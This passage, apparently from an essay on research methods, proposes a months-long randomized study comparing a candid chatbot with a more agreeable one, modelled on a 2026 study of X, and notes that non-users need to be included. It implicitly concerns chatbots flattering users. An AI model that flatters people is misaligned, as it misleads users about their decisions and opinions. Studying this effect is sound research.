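The 2026 study of X is a useful model for this kind of research. A chatbot company could randomly assign people to a candid or a more agreeable version for several months, then ask about their relationships, decisions and opinions. The experiment would also need to include people who had never used a chatbot, because a study of existing users alone could miss effects that had already happened, as the X study could have.
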